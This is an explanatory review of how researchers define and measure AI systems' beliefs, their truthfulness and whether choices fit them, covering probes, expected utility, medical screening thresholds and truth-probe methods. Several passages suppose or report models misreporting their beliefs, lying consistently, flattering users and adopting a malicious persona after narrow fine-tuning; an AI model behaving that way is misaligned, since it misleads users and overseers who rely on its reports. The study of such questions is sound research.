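# Beliefs and choices in AI systems: how each relation is defined and measured

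## Belief, truth and choice: the two relations

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that makes decisions can go wrong by having false beliefs or by making choices that do not match its beliefs. Suppose a medical system leaves out a test that a patient needed. It may have underestimated the patient's risk, or it may have judged the risk correctly and still left out the test. Better information would help only if the system had underestimated the risk.

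Most experiments on the subject use language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents built on these models, programs that observe an environment and act in it step by step. It divides a decision into a belief about the current situation, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. A fault in any of these parts can produce much the same behaviour, so observing the behaviour is often not enough to identify which part is at fault.

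### Internal states and probes

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose constants have been adjusted by training. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model uses one. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network converts each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers reworks these lists, moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. The network uses the last token's list after the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

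A network's internal states, also called activations, are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Researchers with access to the network can record all of them, or change some and see how the output changes. Nobody can do this nearly as precisely with a human brain. But activations are hard to interpret because they aren't labeled with what they represent.

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a given fact off the internal states. They run many inputs with known answers through the network, record the internal states as numbers, and fit the probe to produce the answers from those numbers. Then they test it on inputs not used in the fitting. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each number by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In the experiment by Okcu and colleagues, a language model steered a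 character through a small maze with a key and a locked door. One of their probes took in 8,640 numbers from three neighbouring tokens and gave a probability that the character was carrying the key. A probe has no access to the text that went into the network, so its answer has to come from the internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person considering a claim believes it.

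The belief that a probe assigns to a system is its decoded belief, and what the system states when asked is its reported belief. Either may differ from the belief that guides the system's choices. A probe can detect information that a network contains but does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the late 2010s used probes to look for properties such as sentence length in language models' internal states, and built a large catalogue of what those states contain. Finding sentence length in a layer does not show that the model relies on it, and the survey urges caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for what more an internal state must do to count as a belief.

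### Belief, preference and expected utility

A belief can be a plain yes or no, but choices under uncertainty usually require degrees of belief. For example, a doctor who thinks a patient is 30% likely to have a disease has a degree of belief of 0.30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that decision theorists often understand probability this way, so that a proposition is likely for an agent to the extent that the agent is confident of it.

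Confidence by itself recommends nothing. Someone who thinks rain 60% likely has no reason to take an umbrella until it also turns out that they dislike getting wet. Preferences fill this gap. A utility is a number that expresses how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and expected utility is the rule that joins utilities to beliefs. For an action A, it multiplies the utility U of each possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

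EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The rule then recommends the action with the highest total. In the encyclopedia's umbrella example, the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If carrying the umbrella is instead worth 4, a soaking 2, and a dry walk with free hands 8, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, and the walker should leave it. The walker's belief about the rain and ranking of the three outcomes are the same in both cases, so the recommendation changes only because the strength of the preferences does.

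Expected utility is a theory of how an agent ought to choose, and people often depart from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, but lists four standing challenges: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. An agent might follow the theory only loosely and still act on its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, therefore allow for some randomness in choice and require that the odds of taking an action shift in the right direction as the belief shifts. None of this requires a network to calculate expected utility internally, because the calculation serves as a standard for assessing its choices.

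### Truth tracking and belief–action fit

Truth tracking is the relation between the world and a belief that is right and would have differed had the facts differed. The second condition rules out beliefs that are right by luck. A model that assigns a risk of 0.30 to every patient is right about the patients whose risk is 0.30, but it doesn't track the truth because it would assign 0.30 whatever the patient's risk. A belief expressed as a probability is right if it matches how often the event happens in similar cases. If 30 in 100 patients with a certain profile have the disease, 0.30 is the right belief about any patient with that profile, even one who turns out to be healthy.

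Belief–action fit is a relation between a belief and a choice. A choice fits if it best satisfies the system's preferences according to its beliefs about consequences, whether or not those beliefs are true. For example, a walker who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast has made a choice that fits their belief. Okcu and colleagues measure misfit with the belief–action gap, which is the expected value of the best available action minus that of the chosen action, both calculated under the system's own belief. The gap is zero when the choice fits.

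Yamin and colleagues likewise separate the accuracy of a model's stated probabilities from their role in its decisions. A decision-maker can sincerely hold a wrong belief. A language model can also state probabilities that have little to do with whatever determines its decisions, perhaps because later training led it to state distorted ones.

Making a statement is itself a choice. A model asked for a patient's risk can answer 0.30 or 0.05, and the answer has consequences like any other action. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) therefore treats a model's probability reports and its decisions alike, as outputs that may all reflect one underlying belief, each with some noise. Experimenters who work with people have long made use of the fact that a report is a choice, paying participants by a scoring rule designed to make the sincere answer the most profitable.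 Under the Brier score, in the version Herrmann and Levinstein give, a person who announces probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. Someone who believes 0.30 can expect 79 cents from saying 0.30 and about 73 cents from saying 0.05, and no other answer beats 0.30. This way of making reports trustworthy does not carry over to language models, because a model cannot receive the money and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

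Honesty, the agreement between a statement and a belief, is a special case of belief–action fit in which the action is a statement and the standard is a preference for saying what one believes. This preference is fixed from outside rather than taken from the speaker, because a liar's choice of a false statement also fits his beliefs if it is judged by his own preference for misleading the listener. Researchers score honesty separately from accuracy, the agreement between belief and fact. A model that believes a risk is 0.05 and says 0.05 is honest, even if the true risk is 0.30. Smolin and Wilder note that deception also depends on belief, since it means knowingly misleading someone, so the word usefully describes a model only if beliefs help to predict what the model does.

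### A screening decision

Suppose a language model decides whether to test a patient for a disease. Missing the disease has a loss of 9, a needless test has a loss of 1, and the other two outcomes, testing a sick patient and not testing a healthy one, have no loss. If the model believes the patient is sick with probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p for testing and 9p for not testing. Testing is the better choice when 9p exceeds 1 − p, which happens when p is above 0.10.

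That figure is the decision threshold, the probability above which an action becomes the better choice. If missing a case is r times as bad as ordering a needless test, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder use this formula in an experiment on screening for chronic kidney disease, with ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. They also present the same choice to models as a bet. At a ratio of 9, the bet wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, so an agent that maximizes expected points should accept it above a 10% probability of disease, the same threshold as for ordering the test.

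Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the idea in medicine in the 1970s, for deciding when to treat a patient without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. With B = 9 and H = 1, the formula again gives 0.10.

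Let the true risk be 0.30. Among 100 such patients, testing everybody leads to 70 needless tests, at a cost of 70. Testing nobody misses 30 cases, at a cost of 270. Testing is clearly right, and a model that leaves it out loses 2 per patient on average. There are four ways in which the model's belief and its choice might combine:

| Belief | Choice | Belief matches the true risk | Choice fits the belief | Belief–action gap | Expected loss at the true risk |
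|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Tests | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Does not test | No | Yes | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | Does not test | Yes | No | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | Tests | No | No | 0.5 | 0 |

(A single patient can only show whether the belief matches. Whether it would have moved with the facts takes more patients.)

A model whose belief is 0.30 and that orders the test has both an accurate belief and the right choice given that belief. A model whose belief is 0.05 and that skips the test has a bad estimate but chooses correctly given that estimate, because skipping has an expected loss of 0.45 and testing has one of 0.95. A model whose belief is 0.30 and that skips the test has a good estimate but chooses against it, because skipping has an expected loss of 2.7 and testing has one of 0.7.

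The model that believes 0.05 and tests makes the right choice for this patient, so an evaluation that looked only at decisions would mark it correct. But its belief is wrong, and its choice does not follow from that belief. If the model is trained to act on its beliefs and this belief is not corrected, it will stop testing a patient who needs the test.

Now compare the two models that do not test. Both receive the same patient record, make the same decision and have an expected loss of 2.0, so neither the decision nor its consequences distinguish the model that believes 0.05 from the one that believes 0.30. Asking the models for their beliefs may distinguish them, but only if they answer honestly. The model that believes 0.30 might answer 0.05, for instance because it favors answers that make its decision look reasonable. Honesty cannot be assumed when the question is whether a model's actions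 agree with its beliefs. This is a large part of the appeal of decoding beliefs from internal states.

Even if it were certain that the model believes 0.30, the gap of 2.0 in the table would still depend on the assumption that the model shares the task setter's costs of 9 for a miss and 1 for a needless test. If the model treats a miss as only twice as bad as a needless test, its threshold for testing is one third. Skipping the test then has an expected cost of 0.6 and ordering it 0.7, so skipping fits the model's belief and the gap is zero. The same is true for any ratio below about 2.3. Similarly, testing fits a belief of 0.05 if the model that tests at that level treats a miss as more than 19 times as bad as a needless test.

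Doctors differ in this way too. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile depends on how individual clinicians and informed patients weigh its risks and benefits. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such differences in the threshold by adding a factor for how heavily a person weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Two people with the same belief and the same medical facts can therefore choose differently without either making a mistake.

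When a model takes the risk to be 0.30 and does not test, it may have failed to use its belief, or it may have used the belief and weighed the costs differently. The two explanations call for different work from a developer. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions, either because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or because it sees a cost in burdening the patient. If a cost of that kind explains why the model did not test, the model may have skipped the test to bring about something it prefers, which begins to look like intention. If the belief did not affect the choice, there is no such purpose.

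## What makes an internal state a belief

A model can act against a belief only if one of its internal states is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding which of a language model's internal states to treat as beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They apply the criteria to a representation (a pattern in the internal states) together with a method for decoding it, such as a probe. The more fully a representation meets all four criteria, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

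### Accuracy

A representation is accurate if the beliefs that a probe decodes from it are mostly true, on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs would help explain why language models perform so well. The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar assumption about people. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, though not about quantum computing. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since a developer could train a model only on falsehoods, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

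Many things carry accurate information without believing anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow, from which a person can learn what animals passed by, although the snow knows nothing about animals. Testing the accuracy of a network's internal states requires claims with settled answers, and the true ones are usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A state that encoded one of these properties instead of truth could therefore still pass the test.

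High accuracy has already misled researchers about whether a probe detects truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that identified true statements with high accuracy, on data that included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probes weren't detecting truth. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

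### Coherence

Coherence means that the decoded beliefs are consistent with each other. Yes-or-no beliefs should not contradict one another, and degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. Rewording a claim should not change the decoded belief, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same answer. The method must also handle combinations of claims. If it can decode beliefs about "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should be able to decode a belief about the two joined by "and".

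Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system's probabilities for "even" and "odd" still have to add up to one.

The weakness of the criterion is that a consistent set of claims need not be about the actual world. A network could keep a coherent record of what is true in Tolkien's novels. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) makes a related point with the example of a woman who can tell from a man's mood what he believes about a football match. If she found only a notebook of his calculations, consistent but with no reference to football, she would learn nothing about those beliefs.

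### Uniformity

A representation is uniform if it works the same way for every subject, so that one decoding method can read beliefs about cities, numbers and job applicants. A linear probe decodes an internal state by measuring, in effect, how far it lies along one direction in the space of possible activations. If a network represented truth along one direction for geography and the opposite direction for arithmetic, a researcher would need two decoding methods, and the representation would not be uniform.

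The requirement is practical because researchers most want to know what a model believes where they don't know the answer, and a probe fitted on known answers is useful there only if the representation carries over to those cases. A network might instead track the truth with a different mechanism for each topic. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. They cite weak evidence for this from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

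Uniformity alone doesn't limit what a state represents. A network could encode sentence length the same way whatever the sentence is about, but that encoding would not be a belief.

### Use

The last criterion is that the model tends to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it computes its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. If researchers push that representation toward "false" and the model switches to the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) applies a similar standard to models' verbal explanations by examining whether the explanations are connected to the models' behavior.

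Many states that are not beliefs also affect the output. If researchers change a model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". The model uses this representation, but only to get the grammar right. A belief's role is harder to test for because it depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform its readers and one that aims to deceive them, but the two models use those beliefs in opposite ways.

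### Accounts that start from behavior

All four criteria apply to something inside the network. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. This view does not require any particular internal representation.

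Smolin and Wilder turned this definition into a test. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. For every case they collected 16 responses, some of them probability reports and the rest decisions. From some of the responses they inferred a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

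Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. Interpretationism is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a gap between belief and action, because it identifies beliefs by assuming that actions mostly follow from them. An interpretationist can treat an occasional misfit as a mistake. But if a system's choices regularly failed to fit the beliefs attributed to it, an interpretationist would conclude that it had other beliefs, other desires, or none.

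Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, use a simpler behavioral definition based only on answers. Following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, they say a model believes a claim if it consistently asserts it, or something to the same effect, when asked directly. They asked models related questions to check whether their answers were coherent. For example, a model counted as incoherent if it said that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, but denied that blackbirds have wings. Coherence varied without a clear trend across the OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral models of the time.

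This definition is easy to apply, but it implies that a model cannot lie consistently. If a model took a patient's risk to be 0.30 and used that figure in its decisions, but always answered 0.05 when asked, it would count as believing 0.05.

In game theory, a belief is a probability distribution over whatever a player can't see. A card player's belief, for example, assigns a probability to each card the opponent might hold. The player revises it by Bayes' rule, which determines how far each new observation should shift a probability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) notes that such updating allows optimal control when part of the environment is hidden. The updated distribution contains everything in the past observations that matters for the next decision.

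*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) treats a model's probability distribution over the opponent's private card as a belief. It obtains this distribution both by asking the model and by applying a linear probe, then compares the changes in each with those Bayes' rule predicts. This definition suits the study of failures to act on beliefs, because a player can have such a distribution and ignore it. Its drawback is that it counts any distribution a probe can extract as a belief, including one the network never uses.

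### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, doubts that the word "belief" fits a language model on its own. He distinguishes the bare model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token, from the chatbot that developers build around it. The bare model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". A reader knows that the first is fact and the second is fiction, but for the model both are likely continuations. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan thinks a simple chatbot also lacks beliefs in the proper sense, because it cannot check its words against the world.

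Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means by which a network reaches it. Tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they track the truth, at least in some domains. Other philosophers start from the usefulness of attributing beliefs and desires to language models to explain and predict what they do. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list Goldstein and Levinstein, and Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, among those who argue on this basis that the models really have mental states. Shanahan agrees that such talk is useful, but he considers it harmless shorthand to say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. The disagreement is over whether success in prediction is enough to show that a model has mental states.

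Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that he was making a point about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not claiming that AI systems cannot have beliefs. He thinks the word fits best when someone goes to check whether a pot is full of water and acts on what they find. It needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, tools or a body. A model that moves a character around a maze and reacts to what it finds there is closer to the pot example than a model that only predicts text.

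Hofweber and colleagues raise a different objection, which holds even if networks represent the world. They argue that a belief is correct only if it is true. It is a mistake to believe you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but not to imagine it. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text alone, adjusts internal states only to improve predictions of text. A false picture of the world would be no worse than a true one if it predicted text equally well, so the states of a purely pre-trained model are not beliefs. Later training can change this if people rate the model's answers and reward truthful ones, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for.

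The comparison with evolution is a problem for this argument too. If states that arose because they served some other end cannot be beliefs, it is doubtful that humans have beliefs. The claim about later training is also uncertain, because raters can reward only what they take to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear.

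### Three hard cases

Suppose a network encodes a patient's risk as 0.30, and a probe can read this, but the network's output does not depend on it. The state is accurate and may belong to a coherent and uniform representation, but it does not meet the use criterion. Under interpretationism and the behavioral definition, it does not count toward what the network believes, because it changes neither actions nor answers. Truth is probably not its standard of correctness either, since training could not have favored it for producing truthful answers if it never affected them. It would be a belief only in the game-theoretic sense.

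Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a model *tend* to use a representation for it to count as a belief. A belief can therefore guide most of a model's outputs but not a particular one, so a model can believe 0.30 and still fail to act on it in a given case. If the representation guides none of the model's outputs, the model contains the information but doesn't believe it.

Now suppose a state drives the model's choices but is false, because it puts the risk at 0.05. It can still count as a belief on all of these accounts. The accuracy criterion allows this because it applies to the representation as a whole, and a representation that is right about most patients can be wrong about one. A harder case is a model trained on falsified records, which might be wrong about nearly every patient and still use its estimates to make decisions in an orderly way. An interpretationist would say that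 this model has false beliefs. Under the accuracy criterion, these states are not beliefs, though Herrmann and Levinstein concede that reasonableness may be the better test for models trained on specially curated or synthetic data.

A state that encodes what most people would say resembles a belief more than any other state that isn't one. It is accurate on settled questions, and coherence tests detect it only if it records the majority view rather than the share of people who agree. Suppose a third of people accept both A and B, a third accept only A, and a third accept only B. A majority accepts A and a majority accepts B, but a majority rejects "A and B", so a state that recorded the majority view would contradict itself. A state that recorded the share of people who agree would give ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓, which is consistent with the axioms of probability. Such a state could also be uniform, and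 training on human text and human ratings would encourage the network to use it.

The behavioral definition doesn't distinguish a belief in a claim from a representation that people accept it. Under interpretationism, two hypotheses predict the same answers: the model believes the claim and reports it sincerely, or it believes that people accept the claim and prefers to agree with them. Testing which is right requires questions on which popular opinion is wrong and tasks in which success depends on the facts. Suppose most people are mistaken about how to stop a nosebleed. If a model repeats the popular advice when asked but chooses the effective treatment when it has to stop the bleeding, it represents both treatments and believes that the effective one works.

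### The coherence of models' probabilities

Most tests of coherence in 2026 use the probabilities that models report, so they measure reported beliefs directly and internal representations only indirectly. One common method is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a share price rising and 0.6 to it not rising. A trader can then sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the price rises and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The trader takes in $1.20 and pays out $1 in either case. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, collected forecasts about events based on stock returns and computed the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. They found substantial incoherence, which was greater when the events had richer logical relationships. Irrelevant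 details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.4 chance of being a smoker, and puts the risk of a disease at 0.5 for smokers and 0.1 for non-smokers. To be coherent, it should put this patient's risk at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models. Persistent incoherence was specific to certain questions, was unrelated to how long the models reasoned, and was a sign that the answer was also wrong.

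Coherence can also concern how beliefs change. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in new evidence. For each, they measured how far the update deviated from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods came close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the tasks that followed.

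Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 0.30, and a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. After a positive result, the correct probability of disease is 0.79. A model that applies Bayes' rule exactly but assumes a 50% false alarm rate will get 0.44. A model with the same false assumption that answers "about 0.8" whenever the test is positive is inconsistent with that assumption, but its answer is much more accurate.

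These results are compatible with the finding that incoherence signals error. A contradiction between a model's answers shows that at least one of them is wrong, but removing the contradiction does not guarantee that the remaining answers are right. Incoherence also does not show that a model has no beliefs. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent.

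It is also unclear which of a model's answers ought to agree. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence within that role, because answers in different roles may not need to be consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a test of whether answers from separate conversations could come from a single probability distribution. Answers that fail this test may not belong to one believer.

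### Whose belief it is

A trained model can take part in thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each. Beckmann and Butlin ask what, in this arrangement, has the beliefs. They reject the model as a whole, in its usual form, as the believer because its behavior varies too much between conversations to fit one coherent set of beliefs and desires. A stronger candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of the hardware.

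One argument for treating internal states as beliefs is that they persist through a conversation. When a model processes a token, it draws on information it stored while processing earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at token 101 uses 64,000 links to earlier tokens. Something a user mentions early on can therefore remain as a belief-like state until the conversation ends. If two users tell two instances opposite things, one instance may believe a claim and the other its negation, without either contradicting itself.

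Beckmann and Butlin also consider personas, which are stable characters that a model can adopt, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Most chatbots default to the persona of a helpful assistant. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can bring out a malicious persona that also appears in answers to unrelated questions. On one view, when a conversation moves a model to a different persona, one mind replaces another. On a second view, every appearance of a persona in the same model belongs to a single mind.

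Whether a change of persona changes a model's beliefs, or only what it says, is partly an empirical question. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which the direction that marks claims as true or false depended on the persona. A probe fitted to the assistant could then give wrong readings when the same model adopts another persona, which would be a failure of uniformity. They also cite a study by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues in which playing a historical figure left the model's representations of truth largely intact. A model playing Darwin may therefore say what Darwin would have said without believing it. The evidence is preliminary, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects that finding an internal cause of a trait like sycophancy does not establish where one AI mind ends and another begins.

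Experiments suggest that beliefs belong partly to the model and partly to the instance or role. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports on ten models trained on immediate reactions that stem from one core belief. Their choices also shifted toward that belief. In roles not included in the training, the shift was 44% to 88% of its usual size.

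Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. Responses generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning, but still had some predictive value when they followed different reasoning. A state may also change within a single conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models had to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, and the target implied by their answers shifted from turn to turn.

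Researchers comparing a model's belief with its choice should measure both in the same conversation and the same role, and as close together as possible. If they elicit a probability of 0.30 in one conversation and observe the decision not to test in another, the model may have reasoned its way to 0.05 in the second conversation and acted on that.

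## Whether internal beliefs track the truth

Researchers can use a probe to decode a model's beliefs about claims known to be true or false, then compare those beliefs with the facts. Beliefs can agree with the facts in several ways, and a probe that scores well on one can fail on another.

### Being right, being calibrated and tracking

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces every evening that the next day's chance of rain is 30% is perfectly calibrated. But these forecasts don't track the weather, because they never change, and they are wrong on many individual days, such as those when the clouds make rain 90% likely.

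The Brier score, which appeared earlier as a payment rule, is more often used as a measure of error. It is the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A second forecaster looks at the sky and says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, because they can usually distinguish wet days from dry ones.

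Most research on truth probes reports accuracy or AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The forecaster who always says 30% has an AUROC of 0.5, and the one who looks at the sky has 0.86. A third forecaster says 60% before every rainy day and 50% before every dry one. This ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1, but the Brier score is 0.223, which is worse than that of the forecaster who always says 30%.

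This matters for choices because a decision threshold applies to the probability itself. Someone who should act when the probability is above 10% would act every day if they relied on the third forecaster. A high AUROC shows that the internal states contain the information, but the probe's output may still be unusable as a degree of belief.

The direct way to test whether a belief tracks the truth is to change a fact and see whether the belief changes. Researchers can do this when the fact is in the model's input, such as a patient's record or the position in a game. They cannot change general facts about the world, such as Paris being in France, so for these they compare true statements with false ones. This test is weaker because the two groups of statements may also differ in something other than truth.

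### Fitting a truth probe to labeled statements

Researchers fit a supervised probe to examples with known answers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted standard probes to four small open models. For the simplest task, they used 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations at one layer for the final token. In Meta's 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers per statement.

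They use the final token because only its activations can draw on the whole sentence, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*.

The next step is logistic regression, which fits a linear probe with weights w. The researchers first subtract the average activation μ from each h:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Fitting means adjusting w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Researchers call the fitted w a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues fitted w on 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest. On the simple city statements, the probe was almost perfect from the fourth layer onward.

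A probe trained on statements about cities could do well on more of them because of something peculiar to cities, so the next test uses a new topic. Azaria and Mitchell wrote statements on six topics, trained each probe on five of them and tested it on the sixth. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 97% on capitals. The figure for capitals overstates how well the probes work on new topics, because that set overlaps heavily with the statements about cities in the training data.

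The probe is trained on labels of 1 and 0, so its output depends both on the model's degree of belief and on how cleanly the probe can separate the two groups. An output of 0.7 might mean that the model is 70% confident, or that the model is certain and the probe measures its state poorly.

### Contrast-consistent search

Supervised probes need labels, which are missing or unreliable for many questions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

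"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a contrast pair: the question answered "Yes" and the same question answered "No". The paper records the model's activations for both versions, which differ in their last word and in which one is true. Only the difference in truth is of interest. To remove the difference in wording, the paper subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No".

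A linear probe then assigns a probability of truth to each version, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The method chooses the probe's weights to minimize this loss over n questions:

L = (1/n) Σ { [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² }

The first term penalizes pairs whose probabilities don't add up to one. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, this term is 0.01. A probe that always answered 0.5 would make the first term zero, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The second term is 0.04 for 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.25 for two answers of 0.5. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for the first pair.

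The loss is the same whether the probe gives every true answer a probability near 1 and every false one a probability near 0, or the reverse. Training therefore finds a direction without determining which end means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both labelings and kept the more accurate one.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The change in prompt therefore affected the model's answers much more than it affected what the probe could decode.

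The weakness of CCS is that many features besides truth take opposite values on the two halves of a contrast pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the wording, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge. Popular opinion, for example, would satisfy the loss just as well, because if most people would answer "Yes" to a question, most would not answer "No".

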